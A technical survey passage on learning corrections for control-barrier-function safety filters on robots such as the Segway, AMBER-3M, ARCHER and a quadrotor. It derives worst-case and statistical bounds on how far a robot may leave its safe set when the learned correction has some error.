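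Taylor and colleagues used each worst-case error to calculate a lower bound on h, and learning raised the bound. The same calculation applies to the wall example, where the robot settles 3.1 cm past the wall after one merged-form update. Along that run, the largest residual is 0.375 m/s, and the largest error remaining after learning is 0.0625 m/s. Dividing these by γ = 2 shows that the robot can go at most 18.75 cm past the wall according to the bound without the learned term, and 3.1 cm according to the bound with it.

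Here the better bound equals the robot's actual position. On the Segway, both bounds were loose because they assume that the worst error of the whole run acts all the time. Both also come from the same run with the corrected filter, so comparing them measures how much of the error the networks captured, not how the Segway would have moved without them. Because the bounds use errors measured after the run, they do not limit what happens in the next run.

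### Reinforcement learning on a simulated biped (2020)

Choi and colleagues replaced regression with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the total reward that will follow each one.

In most robot applications the action is a set of motor torques. Here it is the set of 25 corrections to the constraints of the quadratic program, and the program still computes the torques. Each time step of training on the simulated RABBIT robot works as follows:

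1. The actor receives the robot's state and the minimum length of the next step, and outputs the corrections.
2. The quadratic program uses the corrected constraints to choose a command, and the training software adds random noise to it.
3. The simulated robot moves, and the software differentiates the barrier and stability functions numerically to find their actual rates of change.
4. The reward is higher the closer the corrected predictions came to those rates, with a penalty if the robot fails.
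5. The critic updates its estimate of future reward, and the actor shifts its corrections in the direction that the critic rates higher.

In regression, each correction is scored by its prediction error, while this scheme also takes into account what happens later, including whether the robot falls. The actor could therefore learn a somewhat inaccurate correction because it keeps the robot upright. That helps the robot walk but makes the output a less reliable estimate of the residual.

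Choi and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it handles all the constraints in one process, and because the quadratic program becomes easier to satisfy as training proceeds. They leave open whether supervised regression would do better. The drawback of reinforcement learning is the amount of experience it needs. The full controller's 133 episodes contain up to 1,330 steps and take about 75 minutes on an ordinary processor, at 34 seconds of computing per episode. That is manageable in simulation, but on a physical robot the same training could involve many falls.

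#### Walking on flat ground

The first tests left out the barrier functions and compared two ways of learning for stability. One learns an extra input that cancels the error in the accelerations of all four controlled joints, which requires 20 outputs. The other learns only the error in the derivative of the Lyapunov function, which requires five. Every mass and inertia was twice its value in the nominal model.

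Both methods kept the robot walking for ten steps, while the uncorrected controller and a standard adaptive controller failed. The five-output method did better on three counts:

| | All joint errors | Lyapunov derivative only |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 20 | 5 |
| Training episodes | 110 | 79 |
| Friction limit | Exceeded in the first two steps | Satisfied in all ten steps |
| Largest added torso weight | 53 kg | 72 kg |

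The added weight creates a different model error from the one in training, and RABBIT itself weighs only 32 kg. These results are weak support for learning only the error in the quantity that matters, because the two methods also use their outputs differently and reinforcement learning can give quite different results when repeated with a new random seed.

#### Crossing stepping stones

The main test used the full method with barrier functions. At each step, the robot had to place its foot within a 5 cm range whose near edge varied randomly around 35 cm from the standing foot. With masses and inertias again doubled, the trained controller placed its foot correctly on all 20 stones and stayed within the friction limit. In ten runs on random courses, the uncorrected filter missed a stone after an average of 5.6 ± 4.64 steps.

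If every step carries the same risk, the uncorrected filter misses about 18 per cent of its steps and would cross 20 stones in about 2 per cent of attempts. The successful run is therefore good evidence that learning helped. It is much weaker evidence that misses are rare, because a controller that missed 14 per cent of its steps would still complete 20 in a row about one time in 20.

The stones came from the same random distribution as in training, but Choi and colleagues also tested a model error not used in training. They returned the robot's masses to their nominal values and put a weight on its torso. The trained controller satisfied the stepping and friction constraints for weights between 43 and 72 kg.

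The lower limit of that range is more surprising. In training, the robot had twice its normal mass, or 64 kg. A 32 kg payload gives the same total but lies outside the range of success. A likely explanation is that the correction depends on where the mass sits, since a load on the torso adds no mass to the legs. A robot that learned its correction with a heavy load may therefore need a different one after putting the load down.

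They also report success with joint friction that reduced motor power by 15 per cent, with damping in the joints, and with links that bent by up to 5 per cent of their length. The method failed only on the robot with half its modelled masses and inertias, which fell before the method could learn from it.

### Stepping stones on a physical biped (2021)

The bipedal robot AMBER-3M is 137 cm tall, weighs 22 kg and walks in a single vertical plane. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues describe their work with it as the first experimental demonstration of control barrier functions on a bipedal robot. Two barriers limit where its swinging foot can go. They are centred on the next stepping stone, and the gap between them narrows to the stone's width by the time the foot lands.

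In simulation, the researchers multiplied the inertia of every limb by ten and left the masses unchanged. The robot had to step on stones 4 cm wide. With the uncorrected filter, its foot landed up to 2.0 cm outside its limits, and the robot missed a stone and fell. After three episodes of merged-form learning, the foot landed at most 0.3 cm outside its limits.

On the physical robot, the model error came from joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia. The controller assumed stones 8 cm wide. The largest violation was 9.2 cm with the uncorrected filter and 1.9 cm after two episodes.

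The simulation figures describe foot placement, but the hardware figures are the largest barrier violations at any time. The difference matters because the real stones were 10 cm wide, leaving only 1 cm to spare on each side if they were centred where the controller assumed. The table shows how far from the centre the foot would have landed if the largest violation had occurred at landing.

| | Half-width assumed (cm) | Largest violation (cm) | Distance from centre (cm) | Half-width of stone (cm) |
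|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before learning | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Simulation, after three episodes | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Robot, before learning | 4 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5 |
| Robot, after two episodes | 4 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 |

A point foot landing 5.9 cm from the centre would have missed the real stone by almost a centimetre. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues show the robot crossing the stones safely, so the 1.9 cm violation probably happened while the foot was in the air. That is less serious, because the foot can return to the interval before landing.

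The stones were wider than the controller was told, to absorb the error that learning had not removed. This difference adds a margin to the safe set, so the hardware result combines a learned correction with a fixed buffer. To cover a violation of 1.9 cm at landing, the stones would have had to be 11.8 cm wide. The simulated robot had no such buffer, so its 0.3 cm violation puts the foot just past the edge of a 4 cm stone.

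The violation shrank by an average factor of 0.53 per episode in simulation and 0.45 on the robot. In the wall example, each merged-form update multiplies the error by 0.2. The reported figures cover only the start and end of learning, so they do not show whether more episodes would have reduced the violation further or whether it had already levelled off.

The fixed-margin filter, tested only in simulation, prevented violations but made the robot walk badly. The robot walked better with the learned filter, but that filter allowed a 0.3 cm violation, so the two were not equally safe. A smaller fixed margin might have improved the gait while allowing the same violation. Testing several margins and measuring gait quality numerically would show how much of the advantage comes from learning.

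The choice of stone layout also limits what the tests can show. A biped with no motor at its standing foot cannot cross every layout, even if it satisfies the barriers perfectly, because each step length affects the stability of the next step. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues therefore first generated a layout that the simulated robot could cross. Choi and colleagues' randomly spaced stones test a wider range of steps, but only in simulation.

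### A margin learned in simulation for a hopping robot (2024)

ARCHER hops on one springy leg and uses three flywheels to turn its body. Its filter uses a simple nominal model in which the robot's horizontal velocity always equals the commanded one. But ARCHER cannot change its horizontal velocity in the air; it can only tilt its leg so that the next contact with the ground pushes it in the right direction.

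A correction based on the present value of ḣ may come too late for such a robot. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2024) therefore trains a network to output a margin that depends on what the robot will do next. The ideal margin is the smallest one that keeps the full robot's future motion within the barrier condition. It is never negative, so it can only make the filter stricter.

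In the wall example, when the robot is 0.75 m from the wall, the barrier residual is zero and a filter corrected for it adds nothing. But a simulated run from the same place continues to the wall, where the robot needs an extra 0.375 m/s. If the prediction is long enough, the margin is therefore already 0.375 m/s at 0.75 m.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Simulate many robots using the current margin, each with its centre of mass shifted by a random amount.
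2. At each moment of each run, find the lowest value of ḣ + αh over the rest of the prediction period.
3. Raise the target margin for that state if the lowest value is negative, and reduce it if the value is positive.
4. Limit the targets to a range from zero to a fixed maximum, and refit the network to them.

Because of the random shifts, robots in the same state need different margins. Compton and colleagues choose among them with a quantile loss, also called the check loss. The loss is σ·e when the network's output is too low by e, and (1 − σ)·e when it is too high by e. Setting σ above 0.5 gives a larger penalty to margins that are too low, which are the unsafe ones.

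Suppose ten robots in the same state need margins of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the best output lies between 0.5 and 0.6 m/s, which is too low for about half of them. With σ = 0.9, it lies between 0.9 and 1.0 m/s and can still be too low for one robot in ten. A higher σ gives more protection to the robots that need the largest margins, but makes the filter more cautious with the rest.

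With the uncorrected filter, the physical ARCHER robot broke the safety constraint several times as it hopped through a field of obstacles. With the learned margin, it stayed safe for the whole trial. It also stayed safe with a margin computed by simulating the future during the run, but that margin updated only about five times per second. The network updated its margin 100 times per second, fast enough to follow the phases of a single hop. The learned margin rose while the robot was in the air and dropped sharply when the foot touched the ground and the robot could correct its velocity.

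Compton and colleagues name projection-to-state safety, which learns from past runs, as the closest earlier idea. Their own network needs no runs of the physical robot, which avoids the danger of collecting the first log with an unsafe filter. But it depends on the simulator. If the real robot differs from the simulated ones in a way the random shifts do not cover, no later episode corrects the margin. Their proof of safety also assumes the margin is exact, while the network only approximates it.

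### Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed hardware comparison used a quadrotor. Pan and colleagues tested several filters, flying the quadrotor five times with each. In each 150-second test, the quadrotor flew around a figure-eight course while three fans blew across it, and the filter had to keep the quadrotor at least 1 m from the centre of each of two obstacles.

The table shows the averages. A parametric filter estimates a few numbers in a formula for the disturbance, without using a network. The depths are approximate because they are derived from the average minimum of h.

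| Filter | Time too close (%) | Closest approach to the 1 m limit | Average distance outside the limit (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learning | 0.06 | 1 cm outside | 27 |
| Parametric, constant disturbance | 53.0 | 7 cm inside | 6 |
| Parametric, disturbance proportional to position | 53.1 | 6 cm inside | 6 |
| Network trained in flight, starting after 4 s of data | 1.4 | 12 cm inside | 18 |
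| Network trained in flight, starting after 20 s of data | 0.4 | 0.5 cm inside | 16 |
| Network trained beforehand on one flight | 0.4 | 1.5 cm inside | 14 |
| Network trained beforehand on two flights | 1.4 | 2.5 cm inside | 12 |

All four networks did far better than the parametric filters but were slightly less safe than the worst-case margin. They let the quadrotor fly closer to the obstacles than that margin did, at an average distance of 12 to 18 cm instead of 27 cm. The network that began training after four seconds of data also shows the risk of relying on a correction too early.

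The last two rows come close to a test of repeated episodes, because Pan and colleagues collected the first training flight with the worst-case filter and the second with the filter that contained the first network. Their results show that another episode can make a filter less cautious without making it safer. After the second round of training, the quadrotor flew closer to the limit on average, and the time it spent too close rose from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, or from about 0.6 to 2 seconds per flight.

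*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports tests of a four-legged Unitree Go2 on a course whose sloping ground pushes the robot sideways. A filter that assumed no disturbance consistently let the robot leave the safe set, while one that used disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the course succeeded in four runs out of five. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. The method describes the size and spread of the disturbances rather than fitting a barrier residual with a network. *SHIELD* (2025) applies a related idea to a Unitree G1 humanoid.

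*Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) uses data from a UR5e industrial arm to learn how quickly the arm's built-in controller removes velocity errors. The safety filter then uses that rate to limit how fast the arm approaches an obstacle. This method addresses the tracking condition of Molnar and colleagues and leaves the nominal velocity model unchanged.

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues had planned to extend their method to three-dimensional walking, with a camera to find the stones. *MARCH* (2026) describes a physical two-legged robot that uses vision to cross sparse footholds, including ones that restrict where it can step sideways. Its controller was trained with model-guided reinforcement learning, which needed less training data and produced smoother walking than reinforcement learning without a model.

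### Repeated runs and simpler alternatives

The table lists how many runs each study reports for its main learned controller, and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Robot | Runs with learning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, 2019 | Segway, simulated and physical | One each | Uncorrected filter |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2020 | Segway, simulated and physical | One each | The whole residual along the same run |
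| Choi and colleagues, 2020 | RABBIT, simulated | One of 20 steps | Uncorrected filter, ten runs |
| Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2021 | AMBER-3M, simulated and physical | One each | Uncorrected filter; fixed margin in simulation |
| Compton and colleagues, 2024 | ARCHER, physical | One | Uncorrected filter; margin computed during the run |
| *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, 2025 | Go2, physical | Five | No filter; filter assuming no disturbance |
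| Pan and colleagues, 2026 | Quadrotor, physical | Five per version | Worst-case margin; parametric filters |

The early studies also lack ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of a method to measure its effect. On the physical Segway, for example, one could compare fitting once, after six runs, with fitting after each of two rounds of three runs. Both take the same robot time, so any difference would come from updating the controller between rounds. Another ablation could compare the split and merged forms on the same logs.

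The most important missing comparison is with parameter identification, in which an engineer keeps the nominal model's equations and re-estimates its masses, lengths and motor constants from the log. The simulated Segway's errors were all in its mass and electrical parameters, so this method could in principle have removed them completely. It would have fitted only a few parameters, whereas the two networks had about 2,400 adjustable weights.

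In the wall example, an engineer who assumes that a and b are constants can estimate both from the first log. If the log contains 100 independent labels, spread evenly over commands from −2 to 0 m/s and each with a noise of 0.07 m/s, the standard error of a is about 0.012. After one update, the corrected filter stops the robot within about a centimetre of the wall, and the fit remains valid where the robot has never been. A flexible network trained on the same log cannot match these results.

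Parameter identification works less well when the equations leave something out. For example, the friction in AMBER-3M's joints may depend on load, speed and temperature in ways that a simple formula doesn't capture. Pan and colleagues' simulations include cases with and without this problem. In the simulations, the filter had to keep the robot outside a forbidden sphere although the desired path ran inside it. One parametric filter had the exact formula for the disturbance and had to estimate only its strength. The table shows the share of time inside the sphere and the average distance from its surface after the first 20 seconds.

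| Filter | Steady pull: time inside (%) | Steady pull: distance (m) | Alternating: time inside (%) | Alternating: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric, exact formula, tuned | 0 | 0.00 | 42.5 | 0.05 |
| Parametric, constant disturbance | 91.8 | 0.00 | 46.7 | 0.07 |
| Network trained beforehand | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Network trained during the run | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 |

Under a steady pull, the parametric filter with the exact formula was as safe as the network filters and let the robot get slightly closer to the surface. With the wrong formula, the robot spent most of its time inside the sphere, though only about 3 mm deep. When the disturbance alternated between pulling and pushing, both parametric filters let the robot go 7 to 9 cm inside, while the network filters kept it out. The network filters also had a margin that widened when recent predictions had been poor, so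 these results do not show how much of the benefit came from the more flexible model and how much from the better margin.

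## What is guaranteed when the learning error has no known bound

A learned filter always leaves some error ε, the barrier residual minus the learned residual. The Segway and AMBER-3M experiments began with no known bound on this error. Control theory still provides a weaker guarantee. The robot may leave the safe set, but how far it goes depends in a known way on the largest error.

### Input-to-state and projection-to-state safety

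Romdlony and Jayawardhana introduced the term input-to-state safety in 2016. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, adapted it to safe sets of the form h(x) ≥ 0. In their setting, the controller computes an input k(x), but the robot receives k(x) + d, where d is an unknown disturbance. The safe set is input-to-state safe if there is a strictly increasing function ρ, with ρ(0) = 0, such that a robot starting in the set

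h(x) ≥ −ρ(largest |d|)

never leaves it. This is the inflated safe set. It shrinks back to the original set as the disturbance goes to zero. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, traces controllers with this property to work from 2006 and prefers the name disturbance-to-state safety, because the "input" is a disturbance and not a command.

Projection-to-state safety has the same definition, except that the barrier residual δ replaces d. It grew out of projection-to-state stability, the version for Lyapunov functions in *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2019). Once the filter contains a learned term, ε replaces δ.

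Measuring a disturbance by its effect on ḣ can give a much smaller inflated set. Suppose a wind pushes a robot along a wall at 0.3 m/s. A bound based only on the size of the disturbance must allow for a push of 0.3 m/s into the wall, which would take the robot 15 cm past it when α(h) = 2h. The wind's barrier residual δ is zero, so a bound on δ keeps the original safe set.

### Deriving the bound

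Take α(h) = γh. The filter keeps the corrected prediction of ḣ at or above −γh, so the true rate satisfies

ḣ ≥ −γh + ε

Suppose |ε| never exceeds ε̄. The bound on h then takes three steps:

1. Replace ε by its worst value, which gives ḣ + γh ≥ −ε̄.
2. Multiply by e^(γt). The left side becomes the time derivative of e^(γt)·h.
3. Integrate from 0 to t and divide by e^(γt).

The result is

h(t) ≥ e^(−γt)·h(0) − (ε̄/γ)·(1 − e^(−γt))

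A robot that starts in the inflated safe set, where h ≥ −ε̄/γ, therefore stays in it. The proof uses only ε ≥ −ε̄, so the bound holds however large the pessimistic errors are, although they make the robot more cautious.

For other choices of α, the edge of the inflated set is where α(h) = −ε̄. (Taylor and colleagues print the condition for ḣ ≥ 0 as h ≤ α⁻¹(δ̄), without the minus sign that belongs in front of δ̄. As printed, it would mean that the uncorrected wall robot stops approaching the wall 18.75 cm before reaching it. At 10 cm, the robot is in fact still approaching at 0.46 m/s.)

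In the wall example, ε̄/γ is 18.75 cm before learning and 3.1 cm after one merged-form update, and the robot settles at that distance in each case. The table compares the full formula with the true motion of a robot that starts exactly at the wall.

| Time (s) | Before learning: true depth (cm) | Before learning: bound (cm) | After one update: true depth (cm) | After one update: bound (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
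| 0.25 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Limit | 18.75 | 18.75 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The bound is this tight because the error is worst where the robot comes to rest. If the worst error occurred briefly somewhere else, the bound would be loose.

An exponential barrier, h_e = ḣ + α_e·h, needs the same argument twice. The filter enforces the condition on h_e, so h_e ≥ −ε̄/γ. By the definition of h_e, this means

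ḣ ≥ −α_e·h − ε̄/γ

which has the same form as before, with α_e in place of γ and ε̄/γ in place of ε̄. If the robot starts with h ≥ 0 and h_e ≥ 0, then

h(t) ≥ −ε̄/(γ·α_e)

For the force-driven cart with true motion ẍ = 0.8u − 0.3 and both constants equal to 2, the uncorrected filter lets the cart settle 9.4 cm past the wall. The residual there is −0.375 m/s², and dividing its magnitude by the product of the constants, 4, gives the same depth. If the filter commands as much as 1 m/s² of braking before the cart settles, the residual reaches −0.5 m/s² and the guaranteed maximum depth rises to 12.5 cm.

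### A guarantee of unknown size

Under this result, an inflated set exists if a bound ε̄ exists. Without a value for ε̄, the size of that set is unknown, so an engineer cannot use the result to decide how far from a real wall to place the barrier.

The original safe set has no guarantee either, because any optimistic error at its edge lets the robot leave the set. Adding a margin m to the constraint changes the bound to h ≥ (m − ε̄)/γ, which protects the original set only if m is at least ε̄, so choosing such a margin requires the unknown error bound.

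Learning can also make the inflated set larger. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues describe the set as shrinking when the learned term is added to the filter, but it shrinks only if the largest remaining error is smaller than the largest original residual. Suppose the network has no training data at or beyond the wall and outputs +0.5 m/s there. The filter then commands u = −2x − 0.5, and the robot settles 44 cm past the wall, compared with 19 cm without learning. The network's training loss could still be very low, because it doesn't include errors in that region.

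Kolathaya and Ames offer a way to shrink the inflated set without knowing the disturbance. Their controller adds an extra command in the direction that raises h, proportional to the input's effect on h. Let w be the size of that effect, ‖∇h·g‖, and c the constant of proportionality. The extra command raises ḣ by c·w², while the disturbance lowers it by at most w·|d|. Completing the square gives

c·w² − w·|d| ≥ −|d|²/(4c)

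for every w, so the robot stays where h ≥ −|d|²/(4cγ). Doubling c halves the depth for any given disturbance. The cost is that the filter pushes the robot away from the edge even when there is no disturbance. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reduces this cost by varying the constant with h, so that the push is strong near the edge and weak far inside. Lee and colleagues build their humanoid filter on the same inequality.

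The method suits errors that act like an extra input, such as a motor that delivers the wrong torque. It does not cover a residual that is nonzero where w = 0, because the extra command has no effect there. The depth also remains unknown as long as |d| is unknown.

### Bounds measured after a run

Taylor and colleagues calculated lower bounds on h for the Segway, using errors measured in the same run. These bounds would hold for almost any network. The remaining error is the difference between the true and predicted ḣ, so if the filter satisfied its constraint throughout the run, the bound follows by arithmetic. It can fail only if the solver failed, a motor reached its limit, or the measurements were wrong. Therefore, h staying above the bound is no evidence that the network will work in a later run.

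*Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) describes input-to-state safety as limiting the largest violation up to a given moment in terms of the disturbance up to that moment. A bound computed from past disturbances may therefore fail if later ones are larger. Suppose an engineer stops the uncorrected wall robot half a metre from the wall. The largest residual in the log is 0.1 m/s, which gives a bound of 5 cm past the wall. If the next run continues to the end, the robot goes 18.75 cm past it.

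An observed violation gives only a minimum size for the inflated set. Another run could produce a larger violation without contradicting the theory, because the error might be larger in states the robot has not yet visited. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, however, treat the fall in AMBER-3M's largest violation, from 9.2 to 1.9 cm, as the reduction in the inflated set.

### Where the bound has to hold

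The theorem of Taylor and colleagues requires the error to stay below ε̄ in every state. Even the wall example fails this requirement, because the residual keeps growing in magnitude with distance past the wall. Ten metres past the wall, the uncorrected filter would command 20 m/s, and the residual would be −4.3 m/s.

The robot never gets that far, so a bound on the inflated set should be enough. But the size of the inflated set depends on the bound, which makes the argument circular. An example from Kolathaya and Ames shows how it can go wrong. The system is

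ẋ = −x + x²·u

with safe set x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. The controller u = 0 is safe, and it satisfies the barrier condition with γ = 1. Now add a constant disturbance of 1 to the input. The barrier residual is −x², which equals −4 at the edge of the safe set. Using 4 as the bound suggests that the system stays where h ≥ −4, or x ≤ 6. At x = 6, however, the residual is −36. A system that starts at x = 2 goes to infinity in 0.69 seconds.

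A self-consistency check breaks the circle:

1. Choose a depth v.
2. Find a number E(v) that the optimistic error cannot exceed anywhere in the set h ≥ −v.
3. Accept v if E(v) ≤ γv. Otherwise, try another depth.

At the edge of an accepted set, h = −v, so ḣ ≥ γv − E(v) ≥ 0 and the robot cannot cross the edge. After one update in the wall example, the largest error down to depth v is E(v) = 0.06 + 0.08v, in m/s with v in metres. A depth of 3 cm fails because the error can reach 0.0624 m/s, which exceeds the limit γv of 0.06 m/s. A depth of 4 cm passes because the error is at most 0.0632 m/s and the limit is 0.08 m/s.

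If the worst error is e₀ at the wall and grows by L for each metre beyond it, the smallest acceptable depth is e₀/(γ − L). With e₀ = 0.06 m/s and γ = 2, that depth is 3 cm for a constant error (L = 0), 6 cm for L = 1 and 60 cm for L = 1.9. For L ≥ 2, no depth is acceptable because the error grows at least as fast as the filter's correction.

The filter must also be able to act throughout the accepted set. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a barrier function that follows a sine curve down to −1 and is flat beyond that point. On the flat part, no command can raise h, so v must stay below 1. Input limits can restrict v in the same way.

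Motion planners that use learned models already include a similar check. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) defines a trusted domain around the training data, where the model's error has a known bound, and plans only motions that stay inside it. In *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), that domain is a union of balls around the training points. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) checks that every position the robot might occupy around its planned path is in the domain. A safety filter's trusted domain must extend somewhat beyond the safe set, and collecting data outside the safe set is dangerous.

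### Foot impacts

The derivation integrates ḣ over time, so it does not cover the jumps in velocity when a walking robot's foot lands. Ames and colleagues model legged robots as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of state. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues also model AMBER-3M this way, but they define projection-to-state safety only for the continuous part.

Suppose each landing lowers the exponential barrier h_e by at most J and at least T seconds pass between landings. Applying the continuous bound to each step in turn gives

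h_e ≥ −ε̄/γ − J/(1 − e^(−γT))

With γ = 5 per second, T = 0.4 seconds and J = 0.1 m/s, the impacts add about 0.12 m/s to the depth of h_e, assuming the same barrier applies to every step.

AMBER-3M gets new barriers at each step, and the interval allowed for its foot is widest at the start of the step. The continuous proof can be applied to each step as a separate run if h and h_e are both non-negative just after landing. The proof does not ensure this condition, so it needs to be checked separately.

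Other work includes the jumps in the analysis. *An Input-to-State Stability Perspective on Robust Locomotion* (2023) combines each swing of the leg and the following impact into one update, and studies how the robot's state changes from step to step. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) develops barrier conditions for systems with both continuous motion and jumps. It requires the condition on continuous motion to also hold slightly outside the set, because the motion there determines whether the system can leave.

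### Low average error can hide a large one

Training minimises an average, so the loss can be low even when the error is large in a few states. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a function of one variable. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, 68 times the mean. If these were errors in metres per second in the wall example, dividing the mean by γ would suggest a depth of 1.4 mm, but dividing the largest error by γ would give a worst-case bound of 9.5 cm.

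Collecting more data is a slow way to bound the error. Berner and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere grows exponentially with the number of input variables. AMBER-3M's state has ten variables. For networks with ten inputs, two hidden layers of up to 30 units, and weights no larger than 2, their formula shows that guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 takes at least 6 × 10²⁶ samples, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ years of data at 1,000 samples a second. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) finds a similar growth rate, at which halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many samples with four variables and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

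These results apply when the engineer knows only that a network can represent or closely approximate the function. Further knowledge can completely change what is guaranteed, as when the engineer knows that the wall robot's a and b are constants.

A high test score also doesn't bound the largest error. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) tests a network that predicts barrier errors for automated driving on 100,000 random samples, and reports an R² of at least 0.98. The mean squared error is therefore at most 2 per cent of the variance of the measured values. If all the error fell on one sample, it could be about 45 standard deviations there. An error that large is unlikely, but the score does not rule it out.

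The average also depends on which controller produced the data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies programs that learn to copy an expert from a fixed set of recordings. It proves that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and both the expert and the learned controller are smooth. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings, each of which becomes unstable under the other's expert. Running repeated episodes reduces this danger.

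### What average error does limit

Pan and colleagues note that an adaptive barrier filter needs accurate predictions at all times, because any error may cause a violation. How serious the violation is depends on how long the error lasts. Keeping ε(s) in the derivation, instead of replacing it by its worst value, gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−γt)·h(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γ(t−s))·ε(s) ds

The exponential factor gives older errors less weight because the filter has had more time to push the robot back. With γ = 2, errors from the last half second carry 63 per cent of the total weight.

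Suppose the prediction for the wall robot is too high by 3 m/s for 20 ms. The worst-case formula, which assumes the error lasts forever, gives a depth of 3/2 = 1.5 m. The integral gives about 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 m, or 6 cm, and less than 1 cm of that remains one second later.

Errors that change sign also partly cancel. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, simulated a system in which h is multiplied by 0.99 at each time step and then changes by a random amount between −1 and 1 that averages zero. The worst-case set extends to h = −100 because it allows for a change of −1 at every step. If all values between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the long-run distribution of h has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only about 4.

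The integral also turns an average error into a limit on violations. For a robot that starts in the safe set, the depth at time t is at most the discounted sum of |ε|. Averaging this over a run shows that

share of time deeper than v ≤ (mean absolute error along the run)/(γv)

If the mean error is 0.02 m/s and γ = 2, the robot spends at most 20 per cent of the run more than 5 cm past the wall. This holds for every run with that mean error and requires no assumption about probability.

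To make a statement about future runs, let ē be a bound on the expected value of |ε| at each moment, averaged over runs of the deployed controller. The expected discounted sum is then at most ē/γ. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with average A exceeds v with probability at most A/v. It follows that

P(h(t) < −v) ≤ ē/(γv)

at any given time t. For ē = 0.02 m/s, γ = 2 and v = 5 cm, the probability is at most 20 per cent. It falls slowly with depth, to 10 per cent at 10 cm and 5 per cent at 20 cm. Reducing it to 1 per cent at 5 cm would require an average error of 1 mm/s.

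A bound on the squared error helps more. If the root-mean-square error is at most 0.02 m/s at each moment, a similar argument gives a probability of at most (0.02/(2 × 0.05))², which is 4 per cent. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a low root-mean-square error allows fewer of them.

Engineers cannot estimate ē from the training loss because of distribution shift, and no-regret learning bounds only the average error over the sequence of controllers. They have to estimate ē from new runs of the final filter, started from states like those it will start from in use.

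The 20 per cent also refers to a single moment. The chance of going deeper than v at some point during a run of T seconds is at most ēT/v, because the discounted sum cannot exceed the plain integral of |ε|. With the same numbers, this bound is 40 per cent for a one-second run and reaches 100 per cent at 2.5 seconds, so it gives no information about longer runs. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability for a whole run by assuming more about the errors, including that they are independent from one time step to the next.

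## Worst-case error bounds from smoothness and data coverage

A network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong at a particular state. A bound that holds at every state requires an assumption about the states the robot has not visited, usually smoothness. If the true residual changes between states at no more than a known rate, a measurement at one state also limits the error nearby.

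### From one data point to its surroundings

Suppose the log contains a label y_i at state x_i, and no label is wrong by more than η̄. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the true residual and L̂ that of the network. Between x_i and a new state x, the truth can change by at most L times the distance and the network by at most L̂ times the distance, so

|ε(x)| ≤ |y_i − δ̂(x_i)| + η̄ + (L + L̂)·‖x − x_i‖

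The first term is the network's error on the label, the second allows for label noise, and the third grows with distance from the data point. The inequality holds for every data point, so the engineer can use whichever gives the lowest bound, usually one of the nearest.

In the wall example after one merged-form update, suppose the new filter's log contains a noise-free point 5 cm from the wall, where the remaining error is −0.056 m/s. The true residual has a slope of 0.48 and the network a slope of 0.4, so the bound grows by their sum, 0.88 m/s per metre from the logged point. At the wall, the bound is 0.056 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s, while the true error is 0.06 m/s. The bound keeps rising at the same rate beyond the wall, so the self-consistency check for inflated safe sets passes at a depth of 0.1/(2 − 0.88), or 8.9 cm, although the robot settles only 3.1 cm past the wall. Allowing for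 label errors of up to 0.02 m/s increases the guaranteed depth to 10.7 cm.

In the merged form, the log must come from the filter that will run. The first network fits the first log perfectly, so a bound computed from that log is zero at every data point. However, the new filter has an error of 0.06 m/s at the wall. Using the bound as a margin changes the commands again, which changes the residual. The split form avoids this problem if the bound covers a and b separately.

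### The constant that data cannot prove

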